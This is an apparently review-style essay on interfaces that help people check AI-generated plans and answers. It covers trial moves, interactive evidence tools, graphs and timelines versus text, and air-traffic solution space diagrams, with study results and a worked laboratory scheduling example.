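In *Thinking by Doing?* (2002), Neth and Payne had 44 students each solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle on a computer six times. The shortest solution takes 31 moves, and a counter showed how many moves the student had made. Half the students could hold down the Shift key to enter an exploration mode, in which moves did not count. When they released the key, the disks returned to where they had been before they pressed it.

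Neth and Payne also told some students to keep their moves down in all six rounds, and others to do so only in the last three. They expected the second group to experiment in the early rounds and benefit later, but the instruction did not have this effect. Among the students without an exploration mode, those free to experiment made no extra moves in the early rounds. They did better than the others throughout, perhaps because they happened to be better at puzzles.

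Among students who had to save moves in every round, those with the exploration mode needed significantly fewer counted moves than those without it. They made more moves in total (an average of 68.7 per round, compared with 55.1), though the difference was not significant, and took about as long.

The students seem to have used the mode to plan the current round rather than to learn about the puzzle in general. Those who had to save moves only in the last three rounds explored more in those rounds, when exploring would help their score. Exploring in one round did not clearly improve performance in the next. A reviewer's trial moves may likewise help them judge one plan without making them better at judging others.

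These findings suggest four conditions that a plan display should meet if trial moves are to be worth making:

- **The move is cheap.** Tetris players turn shapes by hand because a keystroke takes less effort than imagining the turn. If testing a change to a plan takes a minute of typing, a reviewer will probably guess instead.
- **The reviewer can undo it.** Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, gave eight people a prototype agent whose steps they could edit. Five hesitated to edit because they couldn't predict what would change later on, and participants complained that they had no way to go back.
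- **The move is separate from execution.** A trial move should change a copy of the plan and leave rooms, orders and messages alone. Tetris players check the column before the drop because afterwards it is too late.
- **A visible consequence follows at once.** Kirsh and Maglio point out that pressing a key in Tetris always has the same effect, which the player sees immediately. Moving one job in a plan can affect others far away on the chart, so the software has to work out those effects and show them.

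The conditions come mainly from games and puzzles, and no experiment has tested all four on people reviewing plans.

### Dragging the laboratory schedule

Suppose the reviewer can drag jobs on the chart with one row per machine. The two spins overlap at 10:30, so the reviewer drags batch 2's spin to 11:00, which removes the overlap.

| | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 | 11:30 | 12:00 | 12:30 |
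|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | | | Spin 1 (Ana) | Spin 1 (Ana) | Spin 2 (Ben) | Spin 2 (Ben) | | |
| Scanner | | Calibrate (Ben) | Calibrate (Ben) | | Scan 1 (Ana) | Scan 1 (Ana) | Scan 2 (Ben) | Scan 2 (Ben) |
| No machine | Prepare (Ana) | Prepare (Ana) | | | | | | |

The reviewer then tries to make the last scan finish before the scanner room closes at 12:30. Dragging it to 11:30 makes it overlap the other scan and start before batch 2 has left the centrifuge. Swapping the two batches doesn't help, because they take equally long at every step.

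A few failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible, but they can show why it is. Sharing one centrifuge already made 13:00 the earliest possible finish. The scanner sets the same limit, because neither scan can start before 11:00 and the two together take two hours. If the chart stopped each job at the earliest time the rules allow and highlighted whatever was blocking it, the reviewer could find the scanner's limit in two drags.

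Other trial moves would show which remedies work. A second centrifuge would remove the clash from the AI system's original schedule, but the schedule would still end at 13:00 because of the scanner. Moving the preparation to 8:30 would solve the problem.

Another solution is to prepare the two batches separately, but dragging would not reveal it because the chart shows their preparation as a single block. Suppose each batch takes half an hour to prepare and Ben can come in at 9:00. Ana prepares batch 1 and starts spinning it at 9:30. Ben calibrates the scanner by 10:00, prepares batch 2 by 10:30 and spins it until 11:30. The scans can then run from 10:30 to 11:30 and from 11:30 to 12:30. A reviewer who can move only whole blocks might conclude too soon that someone has to start at 8:30.

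### Acting on the evidence behind an AI answer

Several recent studies have let people manipulate AI output, or the evidence for it, while checking it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool for checking web agents, AI systems that browse websites for a user. The tool selects the pages the agent relied on and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one task, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in nearby Highland Park. With the tool, the user can notice the wrong location on the page, correct it and see the new results.

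Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a conventional chat-style interface with links to the agent's sources for the other four. Both interfaces included the full agent trace, so the experiment tested the effect of adding live pages to the trace rather than replacing it.

| | Conventional interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
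| Participant's answer correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Correct overall | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Mean time, correct answers only | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Effort from 1 to 7, correct answers only | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. When the agent was wrong, HANSEL's advantage was two correct answers out of 28. Participants who noticed an error but failed to find the right answer were counted as incorrect, so these scores don't exactly measure how often people detected errors.

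People with the conventional interface often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. This is also an epistemic action, but it takes a lot of effort. Half of those who reached the correct answer with HANSEL did so without leaving the tool, compared with 2 out of 42 for the conventional interface.

Some participants used the live pages to start their own investigation. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without carefully examining whether those steps were right. Making an answer easier to test doesn't ensure that people test it, and participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Live pages also don't fully separate checking from execution. Changing a search location is harmless, but pressing a "buy" button presumably would not be.

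### Chat windows and branching

An ordinary chat window meets the four conditions poorly. To try a change, the reviewer must type a request, the result may arrive as a block of new text, and the system may change parts of the plan that the reviewer wanted to keep. This is an inference from the conditions, though data from Sabouri and colleagues are consistent with it.

PISTA, an agent that works in Excel, pauses after each substantial change, shows the formula it used, and lets the user correct that step alone. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison. The researchers who built PISTA compared it with an agent that did the whole task at once and then wrote a summary. Many users of that agent were reluctant to ask for corrections because they worried it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet. Requests to that agent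 averaged 27.6 words, compared with 12.9 for PISTA.

Of the 16 participants, 15 used branches, typically three times. With PISTA, participants could explain more of what the agent had done, but they completed about as much of the task (53%) as without it (50%). The number of problems found in a session rose only from 1.75 to 2.12, and that count includes problems the software flagged. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

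### Trying changes to schedules

*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) describes a system that plans a week's use of household appliances and a battery to keep energy costs down. Users could ask contrastive questions ("why this and not that?"), such as why the washing machine doesn't run on Monday evening. The system treats the question as an extra requirement, in this case that the machine run on Monday evening. It then looks for the best schedule that satisfies both the original requirements and the new one, and displays it for comparison with the original schedule. In the laboratory, the extra requirement would be "finish scanning by 12:30", and the useful answer would be that no schedule satisfies all the requirements.

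Some of the study's 128 participants could ask questions, while the others saw only the recommended schedule. Those who could ask were more satisfied with the schedule, rated it more helpful, and tended to understand it better. These results come from a questionnaire, which is weak evidence about checking, and greater satisfaction with a schedule is a bad sign if the schedule contains an error. The planner could take up to three minutes on a problem, much longer than the instant response that makes trial moves useful in Tetris.

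In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) asked 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utilities, to improve schedules for workers who travel between jobs. The employees did half the questions by hand and half with a tool that tests whether moving one job to another worker, or swapping two jobs, would reduce the largest workload. It also checks skills and equipment. Accuracy was 54% by hand and 74% with the tool, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

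That is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but it is weaker evidence for trial moves in plan review than its size suggests. A schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, so people using the tool could see whether their answer would pass. A schedule passed if no single move or swap would improve it, although two changes together still might. For one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best available. The employees also knew they were supposed to improve each schedule, so the study did not measure whether they could tell flawed schedules from sound ones.

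People did worst on a question about a job that needed two instruments, which the schedule had given to different workers. Only 29% gave a correct schedule. The solution was to move one of the instruments, but the tool's suggestions led people in a loop of moving the job, which didn't solve the problem. As with the single block of preparation in the laboratory, people explored the moves that the tool made easy.

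### Interaction and layout change together

All four interactive tools also changed the information people saw. HANSEL reduced the average number of pages from 5.18 to 2.36 and highlighted the relevant passages in red. Participants rated the highlighting (4.79 out of 5) about as useful as being able to interact with the pages (4.64). PISTA put formulas next to explanations of what they did. The Terranova employees got diagrams and a list of suggested changes, and the household planner showed people a second schedule.

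The benefits could therefore come from better selection and layout rather than from the trial moves. In the laboratory example, the chart with a row per machine shows the centrifuge clash before anyone moves a job. Neth and Payne came closest to separating the two effects, because all their students saw the same disks but only some could try moves without counting them. An equivalent test of plan review would give everyone the same chart, let only half the people move jobs, and include sound schedules so that researchers could calculate d′. None of the four studies of AI-generated answers and schedules made that comparison.

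## Graphs, timelines and maps compared with text

Position on a page can stand for different things. In a graph, made of boxes joined by arrows, it shows which steps depend on which. On a timeline it shows when each job happens and what the job uses, and on a map it shows where things are. The example of Ana and Ben's centrifuge suggests that the right layout should make an error easier to find. Few experiments have tested this by giving people the same material as text and in a spatial form, and most of those did not measure whether people found errors.

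### What each layout makes visible

Graphs suit errors of order and dependence. The laboratory's rules about order would give a graph with these paths:

- Prepare both batches → spin batch 1 → scan batch 1
- Prepare both batches → spin batch 2 → scan batch 2
- Calibrate the scanner → both scans

If the AI system had left out the calibration, the missing hour would look like spare scanner time on a timeline. In the graph, each scan would have one arrow leading into it instead of two, but only a reviewer who expected two would notice. To make such omissions visible in AI-generated plans, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) propose in *VizXP* that each action be drawn with a socket for every condition that must hold before it can start. An empty socket means that a condition is missing, but the software can draw a socket only if it already has the rule that the action requires that condition.

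A graph can also reveal a loop, where two steps each depend on the other, or a step that contributes nothing to the goal. It doesn't normally show the centrifuge overlap, because neither spin depends on the other and the two are on separate branches.

Timelines show overlaps and idle time, as well as missed deadlines if someone has drawn the deadlines in. *Actor-Focused Interactive Visualization for AI Planning* (Dias Cantareira, Canal and Borgo, 2022) gives the example of a plan for four robotic rovers that collect samples and send their data to one lander. The timeline has a row per rover, and long gaps in two of the rows show that those rovers are idle much of the time. The cause is harder to see because the lander has no row. When the designers highlighted every action that used the lander, they saw that it was busy almost all the time after the first ten seconds. The plan broke no rules,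 but the lander was a bottleneck, and adding a second one would cut the plan from 137 seconds to 93.

Maps show when places in a plan are in the wrong area or too far apart. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asked Google's Gemini to plan a trip to the northern part of an unfamiliar destination and include a certain waterfall. The waterfall was in the south, but Gemini added it to the itinerary without mentioning this. Someone who has never been there can't spot the problem in a list of place names, but a map would show the waterfall far from everything else.

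A floor plan might also expose a hidden assumption in the laboratory schedule. Ana's scan starts at 11:00, when her spin ends, so the schedule assumes that carrying the samples to the scanner takes no time. If the scanner is in another building, the schedule won't work. But a floor plan has no times on it, so it would not show the centrifuge overlap.

### An experiment on checking AI reasoning

The most direct comparison of text with a spatial layout comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They used worked solutions to school mathematics problems rather than plans, but the task resembles plan review because the reader checks a series of steps for one that is wrong. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long.

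The researchers assembled 500 solutions of four to seven steps each. Of these, 450 contained a planted error, with 50 examples of each of nine types, including wrong calculations, missing steps, invented facts and failures to convert units. A language model then produced every solution in four formats:

- **Plain text:** the problem, the steps as ordinary paragraphs, and the answer.
- **Structured text:** the same steps in separate blocks, which appear one at a time.
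- **Code-like steps:** a line of simplified program code for each step, with a panel showing the current value of each variable.
- **Graph:** boxes for the quantities and arrows for the operations that connect them, running from left to right, with some text underneath.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates and gave each of them ten solutions, all in one randomly chosen format. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, which step was wrong. There was no time limit. They excluded four students who averaged less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per solution, leaving 125. The p-values in the table are for comparisons of each format with plain text, corrected for multiple comparisons.

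| Format | Solutions judged correctly | p | Wrong step identified | p | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | | 66.1% | | 64.7 seconds |
| Structured text | 80.6% | 0.047 | 79.3% | 0.045 | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 0.023 | 80.1% | 0.021 | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 0.003 | 85.2% | <0.001 | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three new formats than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. The three new formats did not differ significantly in how often students judged solutions correctly, and no two of the four formats differed significantly in how long students took. The formats also did not differ significantly for any single type of error, but each student saw only one example of each type, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

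The paper also reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall test across the four formats on each of the three measures. Three measures are very unlikely to give identical values, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The overall test is therefore poor evidence that format affected time.

### Did the graph help people detect errors?

The first measure, which Zhou and colleagues call an error detection rate, is actually the share of all solutions, right and wrong, that students judged correctly. Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one, the same proportions as in the full set. A student who marked all ten as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format.

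With this mix, a format could raise scores just by making people more suspicious. The earlier example of a reviewer who catches 70% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones would score 72% when nine items in ten are flawed. Moving to a neutral criterion would raise that reviewer's score to about 82%, even if they got no better at telling flawed items from sound ones. This 10-point gain is roughly the difference between plain text and the new formats. The experiment can't settle whether this happened, because it had only about 31 correct solutions per format on which to measure false alarms. The researchers explain that a balanced test of all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per person, and they were worried about fatigue.

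The results for identifying the wrong step are better evidence. Rejecting everything doesn't help a student find the wrong step, and a random guess would be right only once in every four to seven attempts. The graph's advantage over plain text was larger on this measure, at 19.1 percentage points compared with 12.1. Students with the new formats therefore probably understood more about what was wrong.

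How much of this came from the layout is a separate question, because all three new formats had other features that the plain text lacked. They put the problem and the solution side by side, summarised the important quantities, gave each quantity its own colour throughout, and had buttons for moving through the steps. The structured text had these features too, but its steps were still sentences. It can therefore serve as a rough control:

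| | Judging solutions | Identifying the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from plain text to structured text | 7.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Further gain from structured text to graph | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |

On this reading, well over half of the improvement came without arranging the steps as a graph. People shown the graph correctly judged, on average, a further half a solution in ten, but this difference was not statistically significant. With about 31 people per format, a real benefit of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the graph itself helped.

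These errors also differ greatly from many errors in plans. A reader could find every planted error by comparing the solution with the problem on the screen and applying school mathematics. An error in a plan may instead depend on a fact that is not on the screen, such as the laboratory's closing time. Even the missing steps in the experiment were ones the stated problem required, so they are more like a forgotten calibration than a requirement nobody wrote down. The results apply best to encoded constraints and to faults in an AI system's stated reasoning.

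### Whether pictures help people understand plans

Several studies used material closer to plan review, but their measures were less relevant to it. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) compared a visual display with text in an online experiment in which people planned the delivery of a package by truck and plane. Participants first received a faulty description of the problem. Some read that planes could fly between any two places, when they could fly only between hubs, and others read the wrong starting place for the package. After they had made a plan, the software explained the error in the description, either in text or with a visual display. Participants then answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to correct their plans.

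The visual display showed a map of the trucks, planes and package at each stage, and a diagram of the conditions for each action. The designers expected the map to be better for explaining a wrong starting place and the diagram to be better for explaining a wrong rule about planes. The experiment couldn't test this because people saw both.

The 87 people with the visual display answered an average of 5.40 of the seven questions correctly, compared with 4.76 for the 83 people with text. They corrected 70% of their plans, compared with 63%. In statistical tests reported in the 2021 version of the paper, which had one fewer participant, the difference in comprehension was significant (p = 0.02), but the differences in corrections (p = 0.41) and in the time people took to make them (p = 0.48) were not.

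This experiment measured how well people understood an error that the software had already found, whereas people reviewing a plan have to find the error themselves. The people with the visual display also had the text explanation and coloured highlights on the faulty conditions. The result supports adding pictures to text when the software explains a known violation, but it doesn't show that people would have noticed the violation themselves. People who understood the error didn't always fix the plan correctly. Kumar and colleagues report that 11 people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still submitted a wrong correction, which they attribute to typing mistakes.

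Graphs can also be hard to read, even for questions about order. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2016) asked people ten questions about a delivery plan drawn as a graph. They ran one experiment online and one in a laboratory, each with 67 participants, who also had to remember eight words while they worked, to imitate the distractions of a real job. The online questions included whether one could unload a guitar from a truck before loading a drum, and whether the drum could still reach its destination if another truck broke down. Participants averaged 6.0 correct answers in both experiments. Guessing would have given about 4.8 online, where nine questions had two possible answers and one had three.

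Nobody in these experiments saw the same plan as text, so the scores don't show which form is better. They do suggest that a busy reader may not be able to follow a plan's dependencies even when they are drawn. In the initial analyses, highlighting the steps that involved a chosen object had no significant effect in either experiment. In the online experiment, a benefit appeared when the researchers adjusted for how many digits people could remember.

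In a third experiment, 35 students judged whether short statements about small plan graphs were true. They were fastest when the graph highlighted the relevant steps. When it highlighted the wrong steps, they made errors on 8% of statements, compared with 5% when it highlighted the relevant steps or none. Most of these errors were on true statements, probably because the students looked only at the highlighted part and missed a step they needed elsewhere. Emphasizing one part of a plan may therefore distract a reviewer from a fault in another.

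Interaction did not help in the remaining experiment either, in which 66 people answered six questions about a plan written as a text outline. Those who had to click to expand sections averaged about 4.6 correct answers, and those who could see the whole outline averaged about 5.2, but the difference was not significant. None of the plans in the four experiments contained an error, so the experiments measured only how well people understood the plans.

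People can also find one timeline design more useful without understanding plans much better with it. Dias Cantareira and colleagues compared their rover-style timeline, which uses symbols and colours to show what each action does and which goals it serves, with a standard bar chart. The 39 participants had a written plan alongside both. They put the plan's goals in the correct order of completion 62 times out of 78 with the new timeline and 59 times with the bar chart. They took about 240 seconds per plan with the new timeline and 212 with the bar chart. Even so, 69% thought the new timeline was more useful, and 15% preferred the bar chart. The study measured understanding and preference but did not test whether either timeline helped people find errors.

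### What a map leaves out

The evidence on maps is weaker still, because the main experiment had no text version to compare with the map. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) reports an experiment in which 40 people with no expertise in route-finding software watched a program find a path around obstacles on a map. They could add or remove obstacles to see how the path changed. The display had five levels of detail, the last being an animation of the program's whole search. At each level, people answered the same eight questions about how the program worked.

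Half the participants saw a program that searches a grid, and their share of correct answers rose from 32% at the first level to 54% at the last. The others saw a program that tries random points, and their share rose from 47% to 63%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone went through the levels in the same order and could revise earlier answers. Confidence also rose by about 16 points out of 100, and it rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiment measured how well participants understood the program, not whether they noticed when one of its routes was unacceptable.

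One of the eight questions does concern a constraint. The program had a maximum path length, and people had to work out that this limited the routes. The map didn't show the limit clearly, and they spent a lot of time moving obstacles around to find it. A map shows immediately whether a route passes through a forbidden area, but the viewer has to estimate the length of a winding route. Zou and Borst suggest adding a text box that gives the current length and the maximum. Where the limit can be drawn, as in air traffic displays that show which speeds and headings are safe, the viewer doesn't need to do the calculation.

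The map also caused a few mistakes. The grid program searches from points, but the map coloured in the whole square around each point. Many participants concluded that the program examined areas, and some changed correct answers to wrong ones when more detail appeared. Viewers may read meaning into any visible feature of a spatial display, even one the designer chose for convenience.

### Why travellers asked for tables

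People seem to want more structure than AI systems give them. Sun and colleagues interviewed eight travellers in summer 2024 and watched them plan trips with Gemini and the travel website Tripadvisor. The travellers found Gemini's text itineraries difficult to inspect and asked it to turn them into tables. Tripadvisor's itinerary, which they could browse and rearrange, was easier for them. They still had trouble telling the main activities from the minor ones, because both systems listed everything in the same way.

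The study recorded what people did and preferred, but not how many errors they found in each format, so it can't show that the tables helped them find more. The 2024 systems are also well behind current ones, though an itinerary in paragraphs would be just as hard to scan from a newer model.

Gemini planned a trip around a conference and scheduled some leisure activities during sessions that the traveller had to attend. A table with a row for each hour would make the clash obvious if it included the conference sessions, but the day would look full and orderly if the table contained only Gemini's suggestions. Some of the travellers already dealt with this problem when planning group trips by putting remote meetings and children's nap times into a shared calendar before adding activities.

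### How much credit the layout deserves

Of these studies, only the one on mathematics solutions measured whether people detected errors. Its results support giving reviewers something better than paragraphs of text, but the part of the gain that might come from the graph is small and uncertain. Neither comparison of a spatial display with text found a significant time saving, and the more elaborate timeline took longer to read than the plain one.

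The evidence that people like visual displays is more consistent, but what people like is a poor guide to what helps them. Tintarev and Masthoff cite a 2005 study by Law and colleagues in which people preferred a graphical display but made better decisions with a text version of the same information. In an experiment with agent traces, a flowchart did worst of the formats tested.

Layout may make more difference in other tasks than it did in these experiments. A mathematics solution of four to seven steps is short and already in the order the reader needs, so a graph can't save much searching. Larkin and Simon's analysis predicts a larger benefit when the reader has to compare facts that are far apart in the text, such as two bookings of one centrifuge in a list of 60 jobs. None of these experiments tested whether people find such a clash more easily on a timeline than in a list, so the case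 for using a timeline there still rests on counting the comparisons it saves.

The easiest improvement for a reviewer who has only a text plan is probably to ask for a table with one step per line, separate columns for time, place and equipment, and the original requirements next to it. This format resembles the structured text that produced most of the gain in the mathematics experiment. The reviewer can then sort the table by equipment to look for double bookings, or put the places on a map if distance matters.

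## Displays that show which options are feasible

A reviewer who drags jobs around the laboratory chart finds the schedule's limits one failed move at a time. Other displays show many limits at once. The solution space diagram, developed for air traffic control, shows every combination of heading and speed that would keep one aircraft clear of the others. When software advises a turn, the controller can see whether the new heading is in the safe part of the diagram.

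### Ecological interface design

The diagram comes from ecological interface design, an approach in which displays show the constraints of the work itself so that users can see which actions are possible. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out the theory. People can control a complex system by reacting automatically to what they see, by applying a learned rule to a familiar cue, or by reasoning from their knowledge of how the system works. An interface should support all three without ever forcing people to think harder than the task requires.

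Traditional control rooms force operators to think harder because each indicator shows the reading from one sensor, and operators must combine the readings themselves. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compare this to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms. Fifteen meters show the three coordinates of each arm, each lace and the shoe, but the operator would struggle even to notice that a lace had broken.

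Before deciding what a display should show, designers describe the work in an abstraction hierarchy, a set of levels that runs from the work's purpose down to its physical parts. The air traffic column below simplifies an analysis from *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018), and the other column applies the same levels to the laboratory.

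| Level | Air traffic control | Laboratory schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Safe and efficient flights | Both batches scanned in time |
| Abstract function | Relative motion and separation | Hours needed and hours available |
| Generalised function | Turning, changing speed, avoiding obstructions | Preparing, spinning, calibrating, scanning |
| Physical function | What each aircraft can do | What each machine and person can do |
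| Physical form | Where each aircraft is | Where the equipment is and its condition |

Means-ends links connect each item to the level above, which shows why it is needed, and to the level below, which shows how it is achieved. For example, spinning a batch uses some of the available hours (the level above) and depends on the centrifuge (the level below). A reviewer can follow these links down from a piece of advice to the facts behind it.

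The hierarchy describes the limits within which people can pursue their goals, but doesn't specify which actions they should take or what the display should look like. *What does an ‘Ecological Interface’ look like?* (2018), by a researcher who helped develop the approach, describes it as a process for exploring a kind of work, with no standard form of display. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems.

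### Building the solution space diagram

Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles to the northeast at the same altitude, flying west at 400 knots. If neither changes course, they will collide in just over four minutes. The controller has to keep them at least five miles apart. The diagram for A takes four steps to build:

1. **Find the relative velocity.** Subtracting B's velocity from A's gives A's motion as seen from B. B can then be treated as a fixed point, with A approaching it from the southwest at 566 knots.
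2. **Find the dangerous directions.** A circle with a radius of five miles around B marks the area that A must not enter. Two lines from A that just touch the circle enclose every relative direction that leads to a conflict. They form a cone, which is a triangle on a flat screen.
3. **Shift the cone into absolute velocity.** Controllers give instructions about an aircraft's own heading and speed, so the diagram has to use those. Adding B's velocity to every velocity in the cone moves its tip to the end of B's velocity arrow, drawn from A's position. The cone now contains every velocity of A that leads to a conflict, and is called a conflict zone.
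4. **Add A's speed range.** Two circles around A mark its minimum and maximum speeds. A can reach any velocity in the ring between them, and the safe options are the parts of the ring outside the conflict zone.

The width of the cone in step 2 depends only on the required separation, R, and the distance between the aircraft, d. A line that touches a circle meets the radius at a right angle, so A, B and the point of contact form a right-angled triangle. Its longest side is d and the side opposite the angle at A is R. The angle between the centre of the cone and either edge is therefore

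θ = arcsin(R/d)

With R = 5 miles, θ is about 14.5 degrees at a distance of 20 miles and 7.2 degrees at 40.

To check an advised heading, the reviewer looks at where the tip of A's new velocity arrow would fall. In this example, the edges of the conflict zone are 14.4 degrees either side of A's present heading. A turn of 10 degrees to the right would leave the tip inside the zone, and the aircraft would pass 3.5 miles apart. A turn of 20 degrees would put the tip outside, and A would pass behind B, about seven miles from it.

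The diagram also shows when a type of solution is unavailable. If A can fly only between 350 and 450 knots, changing speed alone won't help, because A would have to fly slower than 311 knots or faster than 515. The reviewer can see this because the zone covers the full width of the ring at A's current heading. Each additional aircraft adds another zone. A controller who has only the positions and speeds has the same information, in Larkin and Simon's sense, but has to do the geometry mentally.

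A safe heading may still be a poor one, for instance if it takes the aircraft far from its destination. The diagram doesn't show this, so the controller has to judge it. The zones are also accurate only if the other aircraft keep flying straight at a constant speed. Early versions treated A's turns as instantaneous, and van Paassen and colleagues found that an aircraft sent just outside a zone might not be clear of it by the end of the turn. In the example, a turn of 15 degrees would leave only 0.2 miles to spare, which a slow turn could easily use up. Later versions adjust the zones for the time spent turning.

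The designers call the shift in step 3 their breakthrough, but they later learned that roboticists had used similar diagrams. The Battenberg course indicator, a naval instrument that applies the same principles to ships, dates from 1892.

### When an aircraft reports the wrong position

The software may take an aircraft's position on the radar screen from one source and the data for its conflict zone from another. Field studies have found that radar positions and the positions aircraft broadcast can differ by up to 7.5 miles.

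Suppose B broadcasts a position 7.5 miles behind its real one. The software then draws the conflict zone as if B were about 46 miles away, in a slightly different direction. If the software advises A to turn five degrees left, the diagram will show the turn as safe, with a gap of more than seven miles, when the real gap would be 1.7 miles.

The reviewer can still catch this error, because the centre line of a conflict zone should be parallel to the line between the two aircraft on the radar screen, and here it would be nearly seven degrees off. The reviewer might notice this with two aircraft, but in heavy traffic they must first work out which zone belongs to which aircraft.

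In an experiment published in 2017, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether explicit means-ends links help with this. The 16 participants were students and staff who already knew the diagram, but none had worked as a professional controller. They watched simulated traffic while software advised course changes, either to prevent a conflict or to send an aircraft to its exit point. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. If they did neither, the software would carry it out.

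All 16 participants could open the diagram for any aircraft. For eight participants, clicking on a conflict zone also highlighted the aircraft responsible, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its zone. The other eight had to infer which zone belonged to which aircraft from the zone's shape and direction. The experiment therefore tested the highlighting, and can't show whether people check advice better with the diagram than without it.

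Each participant completed four measured runs, with simple or complex traffic and with or without a fault. Each run included four pieces of advice. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not what kind or how many aircraft would have them.

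| Measure | Result for the group with explicit links |
|---|---|
| Identifying the faulty aircraft and the type of error | Better in complex traffic (p = 0.046) |
| Rejecting wrong advice | More rejections, but not significantly |
| Accepting sound advice | No significant difference; both groups accepted most of it |
| Number of diagrams opened | Higher in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.035) |
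| Time to respond | Longer in simple traffic with a fault (p = 0.046) |
| Workload | No significant difference |

The improvement in diagnosis fits earlier experiments in process control, where showing related data together helped operators diagnose faulty sensors. The improvement is weak evidence by itself, because each group had only eight people and the researchers tested many measures, so one result at p = 0.046 could easily be due to chance.

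Participants often accepted wrong advice, and one person in each group accepted all of it. On average, participants agreed with the advice less in runs with a fault (p = 0.019), so they seem to have had some sense that something was wrong.

The simulator's design partly explains this. Participants could steer an aircraft themselves only after accepting or rejecting advice for it. Ten of the 16 used the advice mainly to gain manual control. They often pressed "accept", the upper of the two buttons, and then steered the aircraft as they liked. Others noticed a position error but mistook its direction. They thought the advice was merely inefficient, so they accepted it and then adjusted the course.

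Accepting advice therefore didn't always mean approving of it, so the rejection rate is a poor measure of how many errors people noticed. The same problem could affect studies of AI-generated plans. Someone may accept a draft schedule because that is the quickest way to start editing it.

How people used the links may also have mattered. The most efficient method was to click on the zones nearest the advised course and then point at any aircraft they were still unsure about. Nobody had taught the participants this, and only three discovered it. Two of them were among the few who rejected nearly all the wrong advice. Three people are too few to show that the method works, but the result suggests that reviewers may need training to benefit from such a display.

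### Seeing alternatives to the advice

The Delft researchers see a dilemma in these results. A display of every feasible option helps people judge whether a recommendation is sound, but it also shows them alternatives, which makes them more likely to disagree with a recommendation even when it is sound.

The experiment gives some support to the second half of the dilemma. People with the links opened more diagrams in some runs and tended to use more speed changes, which suggests they saw solutions other than the advised one. But both groups accepted most of the sound advice, and the rule about manual control gave people a reason to interfere that was unrelated to the diagram. The experiment didn't measure how often people reject sound advice because they have seen an alternative they prefer.

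Disagreement also isn't always harmful. In signal detection terms, a controller who replaces one safe turn with another has raised a false alarm, but may have lost only a few seconds. The change matters more if other people have already arranged their work around the plan, or if the reviewer's alternative contains an error the software had avoided. However, a reviewer who never sees an alternative will have trouble noticing that a plan is legal but poor.

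Matching advice to the way the operator usually solves similar problems, which researchers call strategic conformance, can reduce unnecessary disagreement. The MUFASA project tested this by showing air traffic controllers recordings of their own earlier solutions as if software had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that this matching improved both acceptance and performance.

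Even so, controllers rejected 23.8% of their own solutions (61 of 256), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page. Westin and colleagues investigated three possible reasons: controllers may solve the same problem differently on different days, they may distrust advice because it comes from a machine, or the display may affect how they judge the advice. Whatever the reason, a rejection is not good evidence that the reviewer has found a fault.

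The benefit of matching is also uncertain. In Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainee controllers used two versions of a display for resolving conflicts. They accepted matched advice more often than unmatched advice. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies, but it was not statistically significant.

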